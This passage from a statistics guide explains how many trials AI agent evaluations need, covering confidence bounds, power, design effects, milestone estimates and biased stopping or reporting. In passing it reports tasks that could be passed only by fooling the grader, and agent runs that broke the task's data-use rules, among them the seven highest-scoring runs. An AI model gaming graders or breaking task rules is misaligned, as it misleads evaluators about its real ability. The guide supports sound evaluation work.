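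## How many trials are needed

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 passes in 12 runs support a claim that its pass rate is at least 78%. A claim of at least 90% would have required 29 passes in 29 runs. An evaluator who has decided what she wants to claim can calculate these numbers before running any trials. The formulas apply to both runs and attempts. They assume that trials are independent, so she needs more trials if they are related.

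### Showing that a success rate is high enough

An agent with a success rate of exactly p0 succeeds in n trials in a row with probability p0^n, and a worse agent does so less often. If that probability is 5% or lower, n straight successes are good evidence that the rate is at least p0. Setting p0^n = 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln p0

The evaluator rounds the result up. To allow one failure, she needs the smallest n for which p0^n + n × p0^(n−1) × (1 − p0) is at most 0.05.

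| Success rate to show | Trials with no failures | Trials with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Good agents often fail the zero-failure test. An agent with a 95% success rate gets through 29 trials without a failure only 23% of the time, and one with a 99% success rate does so 75% of the time. A test that allows one failure in 46 trials needs about 60% more trials, but the 99% agent passes it 92% of the time.

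### Capping a rate after no successes

When all n runs fail, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit solves (1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 10% for 30 failed runs and 3% for 100, while the exact limits are 9.5% and 2.95%. The upper limit of a two-sided interval is about 3.7/n.

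*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this bound to tests that try to provoke harmful output from a model. If a model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, a test needs 299 prompts to have less than a 5% chance of finding no harmful responses. AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts, is large enough for that, but not for a harm rate of 0.1%, which requires 2,995 prompts.

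A clean result also does little to distinguish between two low rates. Kaur calculates that if the harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. McGrath and Burke (2024) note in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events* that an event with a probability of one in a thousand fails to appear in 100 trials more than 90% of the time, so those trials reveal little about the probability's order of magnitude.

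An upper limit on q also means little if the task was impossible or the runs never really started. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined 125 command-line tasks that no agent had legitimately passed, and kept only 78 after checks that included running the task author's own solution. They excluded 14 tasks because that solution failed, 8 because most failures came from the infrastructure, 4 because they could be passed only by fooling the grader, and 21 because there was too little evidence that a solution existed.

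One of the surviving tasks had 33 failed runs. If these were independent runs of similar agents, the upper bound on the pass rate would be 8.7%. Another task had 18 failed runs, for which the formula gives an upper bound of 15.3%. But all 18 ended in infrastructure failures before the agent had done any real work, so they don't measure its ability.

### Estimating a rate

To estimate a rate to within a margin δ, the evaluator can set the half-width of the textbook interval equal to δ and solve for n:

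n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/δ²

*Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, uses this formula for planning, which requires a guess at p. For a margin of 10 percentage points, the formula gives 97 trials if p is 0.5 and 35 if p is 0.1. Guessing 0.5 is safe because p(1 − p), and so the number of trials, is largest there. With that guess, halving the margin to five points takes about four times as many trials, or 385.

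A margin of ten points is useless for a pass rate of 2%. For small rates, McGrath and Burke recommend choosing the margin as a share of the rate, between 10% and 50%. If that share is ε, then δ = εq, and the formula becomes

n = 1.96² × (1 − q)/(ε²q)

It takes 361 runs to estimate the four-result task's 6.25% pass rate to within 40% of its value, or 2.5 percentage points either way. For a pass rate of 1%, the same relative precision takes about 2,400 runs. An evaluator reporting a Clopper-Pearson interval needs about 40% more runs.

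### Comparing two models

With n runs of each model, the standard error of the difference between their observed pass rates is √((q1(1 − q1) + q2(1 − q2))/n). The difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. An observed difference falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one 20% of the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, known as 80% power, the true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which gives

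n = 2.80² × (q1(1 − q1) + q2(1 − q2))/(q1 − q2)²

Distinguishing a 30% pass rate from a 60% pass rate takes 40 runs per model, or about 50 with the more conservative Fisher's exact test. Distinguishing 30% from 50% takes 91 runs per model, and 30% from 40% takes about 350.

AISI ran each of the two Claude Mythos Preview checkpoints ten times. With that many runs each, a comparison between true pass rates of 30% and 60% would give a significant result on Fisher's test only 12% of the time.

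The same formula works for average scores, with the variance of the score in place of q(1 − q). In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six agents on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times at each of two temperature settings, for 60,000 runs in total. For each agent and setting, the highest of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above the lowest.

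The scores had a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with this much variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 repetitions of the whole benchmark per agent, or 4,500 runs, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 repetitions, or 18,000 runs. Published improvements of two or three points that rest on a single repetition may therefore be noise.

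### Variation between identical runs

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this noise. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail when the same model tried them twice at temperature zero. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change a token, and every later token depends on it. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs that matched for 93 tokens before the model planned to "search" for some code in the first and to "check" it in the second, and it fixed the bug only in the second.

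The noise comes from tasks that an agent passes on some trials and fails on others. *AgentLens* (2026) evaluated one coding model five times on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

Continuous scores can be just as noisy. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination was larger than the gap between the best and worst average scores of the six combinations.

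When each combination was run three times, the weaker one ranked first in 28% to 44% of comparisons. Detecting the observed differences between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. These figures come from a single task, so other tasks may need more or fewer runs.

### Scoring runs or scoring attempts

An evaluator who wants to know p can record every sub-result or only the final reward. Suppose she wants a standard error of 5% of p in the four-result task, where p is 0.5. With n scored attempts, the relative standard error is √((1 − p)/(pn)), so she needs

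n = (1 − p)/(p × 0.05²) = 400 attempts

At four attempts per run, that takes 100 runs.

If she has only the rewards from R runs, the relative standard error of q is √((1 − q)/(qR)). Taking the Nth root of q divides a small relative error by N, so she needs

R = (1 − q)/(q × N² × 0.05²) = 375 runs

In general, pass/fail scoring takes p(1 − q)/(Nq(1 − p)) times as many runs:

| p | N = 4 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
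|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 102 | 52,000 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 146 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Scoring each attempt helps most when the agent rarely passes, because when it nearly always passes, we can already infer almost everything about the attempts from the reward they produced.

A total of 100 runs is enough only if the agent makes all four attempts every time. If a run ends at the first failure, it contains 1.9 attempts on average, and the evaluator needs about 213 runs. If attempts in the same run have a correlation of 0.3, she needs 190 complete runs. Scoring every attempt also takes more judging, but that usually costs less than additional long runs.

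The advantage disappears for zero-failure tests. Showing that q is at least q0 takes ln 0.05/ln q0 runs. The matching rate per attempt is q0^(1/N), whose logarithm is 1/N as large, so testing that rate takes N times as many attempts as the first test takes runs. Each run contains N attempts, so both tests use the same total number of attempts.

Scoring each attempt is most useful when the agent gets nothing right. If p were 0.5, the chance of five failures in five attempts would be only 3.1% (0.5^5). With rewards alone, ruling out a p of 0.5 takes 47 failed runs, or 188 attempts.

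### Starting from intermediate states

A pass rate is harder to estimate when each stage of a task depends on the one before. If a task has four stages and an agent gets through each one 10% of the time after completing the previous stages, its pass rate is 1 in 10,000. Estimating this with a relative standard error of 20% would take about 250,000 runs from the start, and about nine in ten would end in the first stage.

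The evaluator can instead test each stage separately, by starting the agent from a saved state in which the earlier stages are complete and measuring how often it completes the next one. The four rates are conditional probabilities, so by the multiplication rule their product is the pass rate.

The relative variances of the four estimates approximately add. With n tries per stage, their sum is 4 × 0.9/(0.1 × n), or 36/n, so a relative standard error of 20% takes about 900 tries per stage. The four stages together take about 3,600 short tries, instead of 250,000 runs.

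Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this *milestone method* in 2024 to test for dangerous capabilities. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested it on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo could sometimes solve, comparing 100 complete runs of each task with 100 tries per milestone.

When a complete run passed only if the agent submitted every milestone in the right order, the measured pass rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for just one task. When only the final answer counted, the milestone estimates were too low, and the measured pass rates of seven of the ten tasks fell outside the intervals. Agents had solved these tasks by routes that skipped or reordered the milestones. Underestimates are dangerous in a safety test because they make a harmful capability look rarer than it is.

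The starting state can also bias the result. A human expert's solution may leave tidier files than the agent's would, which makes the next stage easier. Højmark and colleagues started from states that the model had reached itself. This requires the model to succeed at least a few times at every stage, and if it succeeds only a few times, all later tries depend on the states those few runs produced.

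When an agent could not complete a milestone, Phuong and colleagues let a human expert choose among its proposed actions. If the expert chose the action ranked i-th by the model's own probabilities, they multiplied the estimated pass rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is at most one half, even if every proposed action would have worked. After ten such steps, the estimate for a task with a true pass rate of 100% would be less than 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates bore little relation to measured pass rates.

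They suggested borrowing from engineering research on rare events, where *subset simulation* uses the same product of conditional probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies it to severe misbehaviour by language models. The method scores each response for severity, sets a threshold that a fixed share of responses exceeds, generates new cases above it and repeats. If that share is 10% and 40% of cases reach the target severity after three rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 0.04%.

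This requires a score that shows how close a case came, which a binary reward can't provide. The new cases also depend on the earlier ones they are generated from, and *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) identifies this dependence as the method's drawback. The study of language models covers prompts and responses, so it doesn't show how well the approach would work for long agent runs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the whole field as still at an early stage.

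Sampling intermediate states is easiest when the evaluator knows every correct state in advance. Before their million-step run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model on random steps of the puzzle, assuming that all earlier moves had been correct. The model didn't fail twice on any of the 10,000 positions they sampled, but by the rule of three, it could still fail twice on up to 0.03% of positions, or about 300 in the full task. A random sample therefore gives a good estimate of the average error rate, but it can miss a few very hard steps.

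### When the number of trials overstates the evidence

Ten runs of one task usually reveal less about an agent's average pass rate than one run of each of ten tasks. Let each score have variance σ², and let two runs of the same task have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of m runs is m variances plus m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

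The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the *design effect*, a term from survey research. If there are T tasks with m runs each, the effective sample size is

Tm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This never exceeds T/ρ, however large m becomes. A design effect of 1.5 makes a confidence interval about 22% wider (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026).

For the beta distribution fitted earlier to GPT-4o's results on *τ-bench*, the correlation ρ is 1/(a + b + 1), or 0.42. Eight runs of each of the 115 shop tasks give 920 runs, but these are only as informative as about 235 independent runs. One run of each task would be equivalent to 115 independent runs, and repeating the tasks could never raise that number above 276. An evaluator who wants to know how the agent does on shop tasks in general should therefore use more of her runs on new tasks.

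If she cares only about those 115 tasks, differences in difficulty between them don't add error, and repetitions reduce the error as much as the number of runs suggests. Bjarnason and colleagues also studied a fixed set of tasks. For an agent that passed 34.4% of runs, treating all 500 runs in one repetition as identical trials predicts a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points between repetitions, but they measured 1.5. Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails don't contribute to the variation.

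Related trials can greatly increase the number of runs a study needs. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) examines agents that write to their own memory, with ten runs for each of 36 facts. A comparison that would need 97 independent runs per group needs 164 at the measured design effect of 1.69. The experimenter can't assign runs to groups, and only 11.6% end up in the smaller one, so the study would need about 1,400 runs in total.

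Repeated verdicts from an AI judge can be even more strongly correlated. On one benchmark in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same answer by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

### Stopping rules and selective reporting

Suppose an evaluator runs the four-result task until the agent passes once and, if that takes n runs, reports a pass rate of 1/n. Over many repetitions, this estimate averages −q ln q/(1 − q), where q is the true pass rate. If q is 6.25%, the average is 18.5%, about three times too high, because a lucky early pass ends the test before later failures can lower the estimate.

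An evaluator who stops at the first pass can still compute a valid 95% interval. If that pass comes on run n, the upper limit is the one for n − 1 runs with no passes, and the lower limit is the usual one for one pass in n runs. A first pass on run 16 gives an interval of 0.2% to 21.8%. If the evaluator had planned 16 runs and seen one pass, the upper limit would have been 30.2%. A Bayesian interval is the same under both plans.

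Checking for significance after every batch causes a similar problem. If two models are equally good and an evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, she will find one at some point about 14% of the time. Repeating a failed zero-failure test also raises the error rate. An agent with a 90% success rate passes a 29-trial test 4.7% of the time, but given three attempts, it passes at least once 13.5% of the time.

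Reporting only the best batch also inflates the result. If an agent with a pass rate of 30% does five batches of ten runs, its best batch will have a pass rate of 47% on average. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Claude Opus and Qwen both had a best score of 0.80 on an expense-claim task, but Qwen did not reach it reliably.

Choosing the best of several results is legitimate if the user will also receive that result and the evaluator measures it on fresh data. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose the best of three programs on one set of flights and scored it on another. The chosen program was reliably better than a program from a single run.

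They first had to remove 10 of the 312 runs that broke the rules on how to use the data. These 10 included the seven highest-scoring runs.

### A plan for 60 runs

Suppose an evaluator can run the four-result task at most 60 times with one agent. She wants to estimate p to within ten percentage points and find out whether the agent can pass at all.

Before starting, she submits a known solution, which should pass, and an empty one, which should fail. She then uses ten runs as a pilot to find crashes, unclear instructions and judging errors. She decides in advance to leave the pilot out of the results, so she can fix problems freely. The remaining 50 runs form the main test, and she completes all of them regardless of the early results. The agent makes all four attempts in every run, and the judge scores each one.

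If p is near 0.5, 97 independent attempts would be enough for a margin of error of ten percentage points. A correlation of 0.3 between attempts in the same run raises this to 183 attempts, or 46 runs, so 50 runs are slightly more than enough. If none of the 50 runs passes, the upper limit for q is 5.8%, just low enough to rule out the 6.25% that p = 0.5 would give with independent attempts.

Suppose that 100 of the 200 attempts succeed and five runs pass. If attempts were independent, the number of successes per run would have a variance of 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. If she observes a variance of 1.5, the design effect is 1.5 and the 200 attempts count as about 133 independent ones. Her interval for p is then 0.42 to 0.58. For q she uses the five passes in 50 runs, which give a Clopper-Pearson interval of 3.3% to 21.8%. She should not calculate q as p^4, because the extra variance suggests that attempts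 in the same run are related.

With two agents, she would have 25 main runs for each, which is too few to tell pass rates of 30% and 60% apart reliably. With the same design effect, however, she would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 24 points in p.

Her report should include:

- the number of runs and attempts she planned and completed, with the number of successes in each;
- the interval for each rate, the method, and whether the limit is one-sided;
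- the number of different tasks, the runs per task and the design effect;
- the stopping rule and the results of every batch, including the pilot;
- how she treated crashed runs and runs that broke the rules;
- the results for the known and empty solutions, and the judge's error rates.
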